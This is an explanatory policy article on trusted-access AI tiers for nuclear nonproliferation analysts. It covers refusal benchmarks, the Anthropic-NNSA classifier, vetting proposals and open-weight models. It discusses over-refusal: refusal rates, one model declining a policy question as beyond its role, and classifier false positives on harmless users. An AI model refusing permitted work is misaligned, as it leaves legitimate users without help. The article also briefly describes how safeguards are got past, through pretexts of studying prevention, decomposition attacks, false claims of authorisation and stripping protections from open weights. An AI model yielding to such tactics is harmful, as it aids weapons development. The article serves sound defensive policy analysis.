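# Trusted access to AI for nuclear nonproliferation researchers, and who should qualify

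## Nonproliferation analysts and how AI companies restrict nuclear questions

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to states and groups that do not have them. Its legal core is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, in which most of the world's countries promise not to acquire such weapons and agree to let inspectors check their nuclear activities. The people who assess whether countries keep that promise spend much of their time reading trade records, technical papers, company registers and government declarations, which is work that AI models are good at.

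AI companies train their models to limit what they say about nuclear weapons, because knowledge that helps an analyst recognise a weapons programme could help someone else run one. In cybersecurity and the life sciences, which pose the same problem, several companies now offer a trusted-access tier, in which the model refuses vetted users less often than the public on sensitive subjects. It is still undecided whether nonproliferation analysts should have such a tier, who should vet them, and on what terms they should get access.

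### Who the analysts are

Nonproliferation analysts, in or out of government, work to detect, prevent or study the spread of nuclear weapons. The best known work in Vienna for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose Department of Safeguards is the world's main body for verifying nuclear commitments on site. An inspector may spend a week visiting a plant, checking the material there against the operator's books and collecting samples for a laboratory. Colleagues at headquarters do the desk work. *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022), published by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory about its research, lists the questions they face every day: who is researching nuclear materials, whether that research fits what the state has declared, and where the researchers got their specialised equipment. Answering them usually takes many hours of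 reading journal articles and sifting data by hand.

National regulators license nuclear facilities, keep their country's accounts of nuclear material and, in many countries, advise on exports. An official may have to check whether a machine that a foreign buyer wants has a nuclear use, and whether the buyer has given its real identity.

Other analysts have no official powers. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank founded in 1945 by veterans of the wartime bomb project, works to reduce the number and spread of nuclear weapons and to bring government secrecy practices into the open. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of a graduate school in California, does research and trains diplomats and younger experts. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a nongovernmental organisation, does research, hosts discussions between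 officials and runs courses. A week at any of these places might include drafting a paper, teaching, and checking a news report of a suspicious site against public sources. Some of the research concerns the subject that models avoid. VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), for instance, discusses the danger that criminals could use an advanced model to help build and target a weapon of mass destruction. Anyone studying that danger has a reason to find out what a model will answer.

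These categories overlap, which will matter when somebody has to vet people by employer. The VCDNP is an NGO, but it was founded in 2010 by Austria's foreign ministry and the James Martin Center, which is part of a university. Sarah Case Lackner, who wrote *AI and Security of the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2025) at the VCDNP, used to be a senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA. Benjamin Wilson, an analyst at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is a former IAEA inspector. The same person can work for three kinds of employer over a career, with the same knowledge and much the same questions.

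### AI already in the work

Illicit buyers of nuclear equipment hide behind front companies and forged documents, but their shipments still leave records. *Signals in the Noise*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a two-year pilot project that searched publicly available data for these traces. NTI, a Washington nonprofit, provided the nuclear expertise, while the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), which investigates illicit networks, handled data management, engineering and analysis. Their machine-learning methods produced 50 new leads for further review from a baseline set of more than four million records. The partners found that automating data preparation could save hundreds of analyst hours and could help identify twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual efforts had.

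At least ten of the entities that the project's methods had identified went on a US government export control list during those two years. This is the most telling of the figures because someone outside the project had to be persuaded. The ten came from all the project's methods combined, so they don't give a hit rate for the 50 leads.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AJAX, a tool that answers questions in the nuclear domain and retrieves the documents that support its answers. They started from BERT, an early Google language model that could answer general questions after training on Wikipedia but contained little nuclear knowledge. In 2022 AJAX was an early-stage research project. Today an analyst can buy a general-purpose model that answers questions about a collection of documents and cites the passages it relied on, provided the model does not refuse the question.

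In a more ambitious experiment at the same laboratory, Wilson and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories tested whether a model could detect theft by a plant's operator. They built a virtual copy of a plant that reprocesses used reactor fuel, then trained the model to spot patterns in its data that would mean somebody was diverting material. The results in simulation were encouraging, but Wilson thought inspectors were unlikely to use the approach soon.

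None of these teams relied on a commercial chatbot, so none had to get past a refusal. Their projects are good evidence that AI helps with the work, but they don't show whether refusals hinder it. The field has been moving towards commercial models for some time, however. *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a James Martin Center primer for policymakers and diplomats, gives practical instruction in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and includes a worksheet for finding uses in nonproliferation work. Bajema expects AI to help detect proliferation and support the verification of arms control agreements, but warns that it also brings risks, including cyber vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a roundtable of more than 60 people from both fields, lists verification support among the lower-risk uses that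 deserve priority.

### One word, two meanings

People at that roundtable also complained that the nuclear and AI communities do not yet share a language. The word "safeguards", for example, causes confusion. Nuclear specialists use it for the IAEA's checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, while AI companies use it for whatever stops customers from misusing a model. The IAEA has a Department of Safeguards, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Safeguards team. Calling an AI company's refusals, classifiers and monitoring "model protections" avoids the confusion.

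### How a model refuses, and what a tier changes

A refusal comes from the model itself. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, the company trains it further on how to behave, which includes declining some requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a typical account of this safety training, which teaches the model to decline requests that may lead to foreseeable harm, especially those that would make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. This doesn't require a list of forbidden words. The model learns a general tendency to refuse such requests, so it sometimes declines a harmless question or answers a harmful one.

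The model also has little evidence of who a user is. It has only the text of the conversation, perhaps with some instructions from the business that deployed it, and cannot check a passport or call an employer. A smuggler can therefore claim to be an IAEA inspector. Models vary in how far such claims sway them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, records that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 does. Anthropic rightly counts this as a weakness, since anyone seeking access could make the same claim.

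A classifier is a separate automated system that works alongside the model and labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Anthropic compares it to the spam filter in an email inbox. Like a spam filter, it can make mistakes. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration at one point flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. The response to a flag depends on the company and the subject. A system may stop the reply, pass the conversation to a reviewer without the user noticing, or send the question to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it chose the last method for certain questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nuclear questions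 were not on that list.

With a trusted-access tier, the company vets applicants beforehand instead of judging who they are from the conversation, then loosens some of the model's protections for approved accounts. It does not need to build a different model. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two sets of protections, a stricter one for the public and a looser one for vetted users.

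Trusted access lifts only some restrictions, and how many depends on the program's terms. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. Individuals can apply for the lowest with a government photo ID and, if the company asks, a live selfie. Only organisations can apply for the upper two, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest with the US government. The company requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, though it exempts some customers. Certain activities are prohibited at every level, and approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks when doing permitted work.

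### What exists in December 2026

The trusted access programmes run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all serve cybersecurity or the life sciences. None of the three companies has announced one for nuclear work.

*Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable restricted model, offers the model to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists and names one verification programme for each group. The system card for the previous version describes looser protections in those two domains only, and its weapons evaluations cover chemical and biological weapons. Even if a nonproliferation researcher qualified for cyber access, the model would presumably handle nuclear questions the same way.

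OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes access for security work based on identity and trust. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, and a biological research purpose that suits their institution. Eligible organisations worldwide have also been able to apply for OpenAI's specialised life-sciences model since September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Google vets organisations for cyber defence through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, and Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google is widening access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners.

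Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as a category of misuse, and OpenAI does the same, but the companies have put their heaviest protections elsewhere. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it builds protections principally against biological and chemical threats. It reasons that a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of classified information and expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) records that experts raised a similar difficulty at workshops run by the forum, the industry's joint safety body. The forum believes that companies can avoid much of it by changing what they assess.

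Analysts may not need a special access tier where a company has built fewer barriers, because they have less to be exempted from. But one could also conclude that a company that cannot judge for itself which nuclear answers are dangerous is badly placed to decide which of them to unlock, or for whom.

Two existing efforts are related to a nuclear access tier, though neither provides one. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* brings AI companies together with nuclear security and nonproliferation experts, but its stated aims are shared threat models, evaluations and mitigations, not access for analysts. Anthropic has a partnership with the US Department of Energy through which it seeks to give the department's researchers Claude and a team of engineers. Some analysts at government laboratories may get a model that way, but the partnership doesn't help those at think tanks or foreign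 universities, and supplying a model is different from relaxing its protections. Private arrangements may also exist. The forum publishes material from its nuclear work only after careful expert review, so the lack of public information is weaker evidence against such arrangements than it would be in most fields.

### Three applicants and four answers

Suppose a company opened a nuclear tier tomorrow and received applications from three people, all invented for this example.

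The Washington analyst, a US citizen at a think tank, traces procurement networks through trade records, much as NTI and C4ADS did, and wants help judging which purchasing patterns should worry an export control official.

The Islamabad lecturer is a Pakistani citizen who teaches arms control at a university and writes about how inspectors could verify limits on nuclear material. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and never joined the nonproliferation treaty. Governments and companies keep different lists of states of concern, meaning countries they treat as proliferation or security risks, so whether Pakistan counts as one depends on who does the vetting.

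The Vienna inspector is on the staff of the IAEA and compares what states declare with what their scientists publish and what colleagues find on site. Of the three applicants, the inspector has the job closest to the purpose of a nuclear tier, but could be rejected for being a Russian national.

There are four main views on whether nonproliferation analysts should get special access to AI models and who should decide. The first is that analysts need no special tier, because ordinary models can already help with most of their work and the rest is too dangerous to unlock for anyone outside government. The second is that AI companies should do the vetting, because they know their own models and already check applicants in cybersecurity and biology. The third is that governments should decide, because they hold the classified knowledge and already control the export of nuclear technology. The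 fourth is that an international or professional body should issue credentials that any company could accept as evidence of identity, employment or purpose, so that no single company or country decides who counts as an analyst.

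## The view that no special tier is needed

People can oppose a nuclear tier for opposite reasons. Some think public nuclear knowledge is safe enough for everybody, so companies should loosen their refusals for all users without requiring anyone to apply (the open-knowledge position). Others think the answers a tier would unlock are too dangerous for any private user, and that analysts who need them should work on government systems (the government-only position). How plausible each position is depends on how much legitimate work the present refusals block, and there is little evidence on that.

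### Opening public knowledge to everyone

Much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons has been public for decades. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. As far as anyone outside government knows, no group without state backing has built one in the fifty years since. Such groups have lacked the nuclear material, which is mostly kept behind armed guards and fortified barriers.

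Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) makes this point in the context of AI. After a series of workshops in 2025, the forum concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting suitable nuclear material, and that getting dangerous knowledge is a lesser one. It added that in the nuclear field, unlike biology or chemistry, it can be difficult to identify knowledge that is harmful in isolation. The VCDNP, which ran the workshops with the forum, thinks a non-state group could possibly make a crude device using public information, so it also considers material the main obstacle. The forum paid for the workshops and both organisations drew on the same discussions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be.

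If a model only repeats what a good library holds, and such a library has never been enough to produce a weapon, then refusing to answer adds little security and wastes honest users' time. A company could therefore answer anyone's questions about public nuclear knowledge and focus on other dangers. It would not need to vet users, so a lecturer in Islamabad and an inspector in Vienna would get the same answers as an analyst in Washington, whatever their nationality.

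Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She goes further, calling Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier Anthropic built to protect them is moot. By this argument, a special tier would also be pointless, because it wouldn't give vetted analysts access to any secrets.

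The bottleneck argument is strongest for terrorists and thieves, who were the subject of the workshops. Nonproliferation analysts worry at least as much about states. A state with its own nuclear industry may be able to produce material, so its main obstacle could be know-how. The forum's finding doesn't cover that case, and "everyone" would include a state's weapons scientists. Those in an advanced programme probably have their own laboratories and libraries and would gain little from a chatbot's account of the public literature, but this is less clear for a new programme.

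The words "in isolation" also leave out the risk of combining information. The experts whom the VCDNP consulted generally thought the primary risk was that a model could draw useful conclusions from the huge quantities of public detail about nuclear facilities that regulators, planners and courts have released. A model can read all of it, which few people could, and might even help to fill in what officials had blacked out. Some of the experts objected that older software could also sift data quickly, so they were unsure how much the newest models add.

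This is a stronger objection to the open-knowledge position than the point about states. Someone who wants public knowledge open to all must either accept that models will compile public facts about the security of particular sites, or draw a line there. If a company draws that line, its models must again refuse some requests, and much nonproliferation work looks like compilation. NTI and C4ADS found their leads by combining millions of public records that meant little individually.

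Compilation is also a problem for Khlaaf's argument, because a model that has never seen a secret may still help someone infer one. Her argument is also conditional, and outsiders can't tell whether the condition holds because Anthropic's account of its work with the US government omits what a year of official testing found Claude could do. Her criticism is still fair as a demand for evidence, since a company that restricts answers for security reasons should be able to show at least someone that those answers were dangerous.

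### Keeping sensitive work inside government

Some analysts already have advanced models on government machines. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes an early 2025 agreement to give about 15,000 scientists access to OpenAI's models, with one model running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Part of the work is meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons worldwide, which is close to what nonproliferation analysts do elsewhere. OpenAI researchers with security clearances review selected uses.

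One advantage is that the government has already investigated the people who work in its nuclear laboratories, so the AI company doesn't need to. Another is that laboratory staff can check a model's answers about the sensitive side of weapons work. A private analyst has few ways to do this, because the best reference material is classified.

Pan (2023), in *ChatGPT*, showed that even an innocent question can get a false answer. Pan, then a graduate student of nonproliferation who specialised in the nuclear trade, asked which companies could make fuel for a type of Russian reactor. ChatGPT named some real suppliers and invented another, a plant in Kazakhstan. When asked for sources, it cited web pages that did not exist, including two attributed to NTI, and made up a quotation from the company's director. Pan knew the industry well enough to catch the errors. Today's models are far better,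 but they still make mistakes, and an analyst without a clearance would struggle to catch one about a classified subject. On this view, the most sensitive answers are therefore the least useful to people outside government.

The law gives private analysts another reason for caution. Although Phillips had used only public sources, the US government classified his design and made it illegal to distribute. An analyst whose model assembled something similar might end up with a document that they could not lawfully publish or show to a colleague. (Part 810, the US rule on sharing nuclear technology with foreigners, can apply even to unclassified help.)

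The government-only position serves everyone else badly. The Washington analyst doesn't work at a national laboratory, the Islamabad lecturer never will, and a Russian citizen on the IAEA's staff won't get an account on a Los Alamos supercomputer. Yet outsiders do useful work. The NTI and C4ADS project identified at least ten entities that the US later put on an export control list. Some outsiders also exist partly to question the government, and it would be odd for the Federation of American Scientists to scrutinise official secrecy on a machine that officials control.

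Government access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that the US government would blacklist Anthropic. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the company had refused a Pentagon demand to lift all its restrictions on military use of Claude, over concerns about mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. Analysts at those laboratories could have lost access to Claude because of a dispute that didn't involve their work.

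Despite these arguments, the government-only position could still be right for the most dangerous requests. But applying it to requests that are merely awkward has serious drawbacks, so it matters how many of those there are.

### Three categories of request

Analysts' requests fall roughly into those that models answer freely, those that they sometimes block and those that they always refuse. Nobody has measured the boundaries between these groups, so the grouping here relies on what companies have published about their safeguards and on a few tests of related subjects.

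Models freely answer questions about treaties, the history of weapons programmes, export rules and the arguments for and against a policy. Even in 2023, Pan found that ChatGPT could produce a surprising number of accurate facts about arms control treaties between the United States and Russia. Models will also do the routine work that takes up many of an analyst's hours, such as translating a company's annual report, summarising a stack of journal articles, cleaning up trade records, or writing code to match different spellings of a firm's name.

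The requests that are sometimes blocked have a legitimate purpose but resemble weapons work in their wording or subject. An analyst might ask whether a set of purchases makes sense for a civilian plant, whether a published paper fits the research that a country has declared, or what public sources reveal about a suspicious site. Researchers who study misuse may want to know what a model will tell someone with bad intentions. Whether a model answers a request may depend on how it is worded.

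Companies intend their models to always refuse to give instructions for designing a nuclear weapon, making material for one, or stealing that material, though models sometimes fail to. Pan reports that ChatGPT would refuse an explicit request for bomb-making instructions, but that researchers had got it to explain how to build a radiological device by pretending to study the prevention of radiological terrorism. They were posing as the kind of people a nuclear tier would serve.

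The Washington analyst could do most of a week's work with requests that are freely answered, and might run into trouble only when asking which purchasing patterns look suspicious. The lecturer's questions about treaties pose no problem, but some about verifying limits on material might sometimes be blocked. The inspector has the most to lose without special access, because comparing a state's declarations with its scientists' publications means asking all day about the significance of sensitive research.

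A special tier would matter only for requests that models sometimes block. Analysts don't need one for questions that models answer freely, and no sensible tier would provide weapon designs. Supporters of open knowledge would have models answer the sometimes-blocked requests for everyone, while supporters of the government-only position would move the work to a secure building. If there are very few such requests, neither change is worth much effort, and analysts can get by with existing ordinary models.

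### How often models refuse

No published test from 2025 or 2026 measures how often AI models refuse the technical questions that nonproliferation analysts ask. The closest is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which covers policy questions. It is a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The team wrote 151 scenarios, including one about whether a threatened country should try to build a bomb and another about how a government should respond when an unstable regime has bought nuclear material on the black market. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences that raised the stakes, then gave each prompt to each of eight models five times.

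Six of the 380,560 responses were refusals, or about one in 63,000. There was one refusal among the roughly 144,000 responses on arms control, proliferation and nonproliferation, a count that excludes the scenarios about escalation in a crisis. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, produced five of the six refusals. When asked in one scenario whether Russia should join a treaty banning nuclear tests, it replied that such recommendations were beyond its role.

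These results show that models answer policy questions freely, but are weak evidence about the requests that are sometimes blocked. The models only chose from a list of options, and no scenario asked for technical help. The team also used developers' interfaces, which may lack some of the protections in a consumer app, and tested versions, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the companies have since replaced.

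The FORTRESS benchmark is better designed for this purpose. Experts wrote 500 harmful prompts about subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, and each has a harmless counterpart that a well-calibrated model should answer. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company Writer's model scored 96.4 out of 100 on the harmless prompts. An analyst who sent fifty sensitive-looking requests a week would get about two refusals if the same rate applied, and could perhaps get around them by rephrasing.

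That would be a nuisance rather than an obstacle, but the estimate is uncertain. The score covers all the subjects together, so the nuclear figure could be much better or worse. Palmyra also scored only 67.0 for safety on the harmful prompts. A model that is fairly willing to answer dangerous questions is likely to refuse few harmless ones, and a company with stricter protections might score below 96.4.

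*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the approach to English and Korean, with 1,235 pairs of prompts, and again groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological, radiological and explosive ones. It also tests for "information leakage", in which a model treats a request for sensitive military or infrastructure information as an ordinary encyclopedia question. Analysts who study military sites from public sources make requests that look a lot like this. A company that trained its model to do well on that part of the test might unintentionally block more open-source investigation, unless it gave equal weight to the harmless prompt in each pair. Biology is further ahead, with its own refusal benchmark, *RefusalBench* (2026).

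Anthropic provides some indirect evidence that analysts can manage without a special tier. Its September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But in cybersecurity, the company expects the public version's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work, because it has set them cautiously while it improves them. Since Anthropic's heaviest protections are outside the nuclear field, a nuclear analyst probably meets fewer obstacles on Claude than a security researcher does, and so has less need for an exemption.

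Anyone who wants a nuclear tier should therefore have to show that refusals are stopping real work, which nobody has yet done in public. Opponents of a tier haven't shown that real work is unaffected either, because existing studies count refusals on questions that models were always likely to answer, or mix nuclear questions with others.

### The Anthropic-NNSA classifier

More public data is available on the nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude, or testing it as an adversary might, in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency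 wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could use, and they built the classifier from it.

Testing was harder because NNSA could not share certain classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated synthetic prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples that NNSA supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the system and repeated the process.

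Anthropic published the preliminary results in August 2025. The classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, labelled the other 5.2% as harmless, and never labelled a harmless prompt as harmful. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* initially described the errors the wrong way round and was later corrected.

For analysts the important figure is the zero, since a false positive is what would happen to them. How reassuring it is depends on the number of harmless prompts in the test. Anthropic's account doesn't give that number, but one can work it out from the percentages. Let h be the share of prompts that were harmful. The classifier got 94.8% of those right and all of the harmless ones, so:

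0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

0.052h = 0.038

h ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were harmful and 27% harmless. In a set of 300, that leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts.

Labeling 80 harmless conversations correctly in a row is a good result, but it doesn't show that the classifier's true error rate is zero. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance (0.963 to the power of 80) of making no mistakes on 80 of them. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%. If Anthropic reused prompts on which it had already tuned the system, the test doesn't support even that limit.

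Few conversations about nuclear subjects are malicious, so even a false-positive rate of 3.7% could mean that most flags are wrong. If five out of 1,000 such conversations were harmful, the classifier would correctly flag about five and wrongly flag about 37, so nearly nine out of ten flags would fall on innocent people. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from the published test.

After the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news, Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations were messier than the invented ones. A second automated step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified those exchanges as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful test queries from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

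A classifier that wrongly flags people chatting about the news is likely to flag nonproliferation analysts more often, because asking whether a shipment could serve a weapons programme is much closer to weapons work. The test might have shown how much more often if some of its harmless prompts had imitated analysts' work. Anthropic describes the harmless conversations as educational, medical or research discussions, so it is unclear whether any did.

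However, the classifier's errors can't stand in for the missing figures on blocked work, because flagging a conversation is different from refusing a request. Anthropic introduced the classifier as an experiment that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic, and an analyst whose conversation it flagged might never have noticed. Somebody tracing a smuggling network could reasonably dislike having their notes picked out for inspection by a company's systems, but they would still have got their answer.

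If anything, the Middle East episode supports the case against a tier. Anthropic dealt with those false flags by giving its system more context, without asking anyone for identification. Better classifiers would help every honest user, including students and journalists who would never qualify for special access. But some harmful requests are word for word the same as harmless ones, and only knowing who is asking can separate them.

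### Running a model in-house

Analysts who run into refusals can also use open-weight models, which require nobody's approval. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Five of the eight models in the study by Jensen and colleagues were open-weight. An organisation that hosts such a model itself has no account that a provider could close, and no outside company monitors its conversations. Its documents stay on its own machines, which would matter a great deal to the Vienna inspector, who handles information that states have given the IAEA in confidence.

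Open-weight models still refuse some requests as released. GLM, which produced five of the six refusals in that study, is an open-weight model. But the VCDNP warns that a malicious actor can easily disable such models' protections, and a think tank's programmer could do the same. Analysts could also adapt a model to their field, much as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did when it built AJAX from Google's BERT. In 2023, Pan similarly proposed giving a general model further training for nonproliferation research, to make it more cautious and more likely to admit ignorance. Pan also acknowledged that tools that are easy to customise can easily be adapted for bad purposes.

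A local copy is also hard to take away. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on July 1. An analyst in the middle of an investigation would have lost the model for nearly three weeks, even with a place in a trusted-access tier.

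Self-hosting is hardest for small organisations. A large model needs expensive hardware and somebody who can maintain it, and a university department in Islamabad may have neither. An organisation can rent an open-weight model from a hosting service, as Jensen and colleagues did for all five of theirs, but then it has to send its documents to the host and accept the host's terms. Four of the five models came from Chinese companies, and some employers in Washington would not allow those models on their machines.

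Analysts who used open-weight models might not have to accept worse answers. On the nonproliferation scenarios, DeepSeek's model gave the same answer all five times for only 48% of prompts, compared with 72% for Claude. But the open-weight models from Baidu and Alibaba reached 66% and 64%, about the same as GPT's 66%. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, and choosing from a list of policies is much easier than interpreting a procurement network, so the gap between the best open and closed models could matter more for harder work.

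There is also a security objection. A think tank that strips the protections from a model has a tool that may answer the always-refused requests as readily as the others, with no monitoring beyond what the think tank sets up. A company running a tier would watch for misuse, so if the lack of a tier drives analysts towards unprotected models, the result could be less oversight. The extra danger is limited, though, because anyone who wants such a model can download the same weights and remove the protections without stealing the think tank's copy.

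Freely available models count against the government-only position. Officials can keep classified information on their own machines, but they can't confine a capability there once somebody has published it. These models support the open-knowledge position, since a refusal protects little if a free model will answer. For the same reason, they also make a special tier less risky.

Whether open-weight models make a tier pointless depends on the requests that are sometimes blocked, and a fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of the question. Working analysts could contribute a few hundred such requests from their own files, and a national laboratory could remove any that were dangerous. Researchers would then submit the rest to the best closed and open models and count the refusals and the answers that an expert found useful. A tier would be unnecessary if the closed models refused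 very little or the open ones answered as well. If the closed models refused often and the open ones answered badly, analysts would be losing work that matters, and somebody would have to decide whom to exempt from the refusals.

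## The view that AI companies should vet analysts

Supporters of this view see the companies that build AI models as the obvious candidates to decide which nuclear analysts get an exemption from the models' protections. These companies know which requests their models refuse, and they can loosen the protections on one account without changing the others. Several already vet applicants in cybersecurity and biology.

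### Why it matters who is asking

Suppose an export control official with a shipment waiting at the port asks a model whether a list of industrial purchases would suit a civilian plant. A smuggler may ask the same question, in the same words, to find out whether an order looks suspicious. Both may need the same answer, so even a perfect understanding of the question isn't enough to determine whether the model should reply.

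*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) places requests like those from nonproliferation researchers in a grey zone, where refusing turns away honest users and answering helps some dishonest ones. Answering is riskier than it looks because of decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a request that any model would refuse into a series of innocuous questions that it will answer. Because users can lie to a model, Wybitul wants evidence from outside the conversation that is hard to fake, such as an identity check, proof of employment or a government certificate.

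Under this scheme, a company and outside experts sort sensitive subjects into categories by field and risk, and decide what users must prove to get answers in each. In Wybitul's example from biology, anyone can ask about basic knowledge, users need an identity check to discuss gene-editing protocols, and only those with a biosafety certificate can ask about the surface proteins of viruses. When the model produces an answer, a classifier checks whether it belongs to a restricted category, and the system looks up the user's credentials. If the user lacks the right one and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and explains which credential would help. In doubtful cases, it might answer but keep a fuller log, or hold the answer for review.

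Each category has its own requirement, so a virologist's certificate would unlock only virology. Anthropic already takes this approach to some extent, since its Cyber Verification Program changes only the protections on cybersecurity.

Wybitul's best argument is that a company can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. An honest user then either accepts the refusal, as now, or gets verified and receives an answer, so nobody is worse off. This holds as long as the company doesn't start refusing more requests. But a company that can send specialists to a verified tier has less reason to avoid refusing everyone else, and Wybitul's full scheme refuses grey-zone requests by default, which would take away some answers that people get today. Wybitul thinks the trade-off is worthwhile in biology, and estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about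 pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The nuclear share might well be smaller, but much of the burden would fall on students and journalists, who would find it hardest to get a credential.

Nuclear subjects are also harder to divide into categories. As evidence that experts can break a danger into parts, Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list dangerous chemicals and their ingredients. Export control lists do something similar for nuclear equipment. However, the VCDNP's experts worried mostly about a model combining many public details, and a classifier that checks one answer at a time would miss that. A nuclear tier would therefore have to rely less on categories and more on knowing the user and recording what they ask over weeks, which many analysts will dislike.

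In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether a model has a dangerous capability and adding protections only if it does. One of those protections is to restrict the capability to vetted groups and uses, so that fewer people can misuse it. They don't expect vetting to be enough by itself, so they combine it with refusal training, monitoring and measures against theft of the model.

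They also suggest that a company could restrict users who often trigger its monitoring. A nonproliferation analyst's honest questions are the kind that would trigger it. Even an analyst who didn't want answers beyond those ordinary users get might therefore benefit from registering, because the company would have a reason to interpret the alerts differently.

But the same paper gives Google a reason not to hurry. Shah and colleagues consider the risks from AI help with nuclear research less significant than those from biology, where attackers have the advantage, diseases spread by themselves and getting started is relatively easy. They still call for vigilance about AI lowering the barriers to nuclear weapons. Under their approach, Google would not need to restrict a model if tests found no dangerous nuclear capability in it, so analysts would not need an exemption.

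Cybersecurity specialists make a more ambitious argument, called differential access. They want companies to actively provide defenders with powerful tools, as well as keep those tools from attackers. The stronger the capability, the fewer people should have it, and the company should choose those people by how securely they can handle it and how much others depend on their work. Attackers will eventually get similar tools from open-weight models or by theft, so a company that withholds its tools from everyone puts defenders at a disadvantage.

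This fits nuclear work less well. Someone who finds a software flaw can often get it fixed within days, but an analyst who spots a front company has to persuade a government to act, so any advantage over the smuggler comes slowly. The test of who depends on whom is still useful because it would put IAEA inspectors ahead of someone who merely has an interesting question.

### What happened in biology

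When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the model passed nearly every biology question to a less capable "fallback" model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate honest users. But its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

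Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it, and announced the update in August. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* lists questions about interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology among those that now got through more often.

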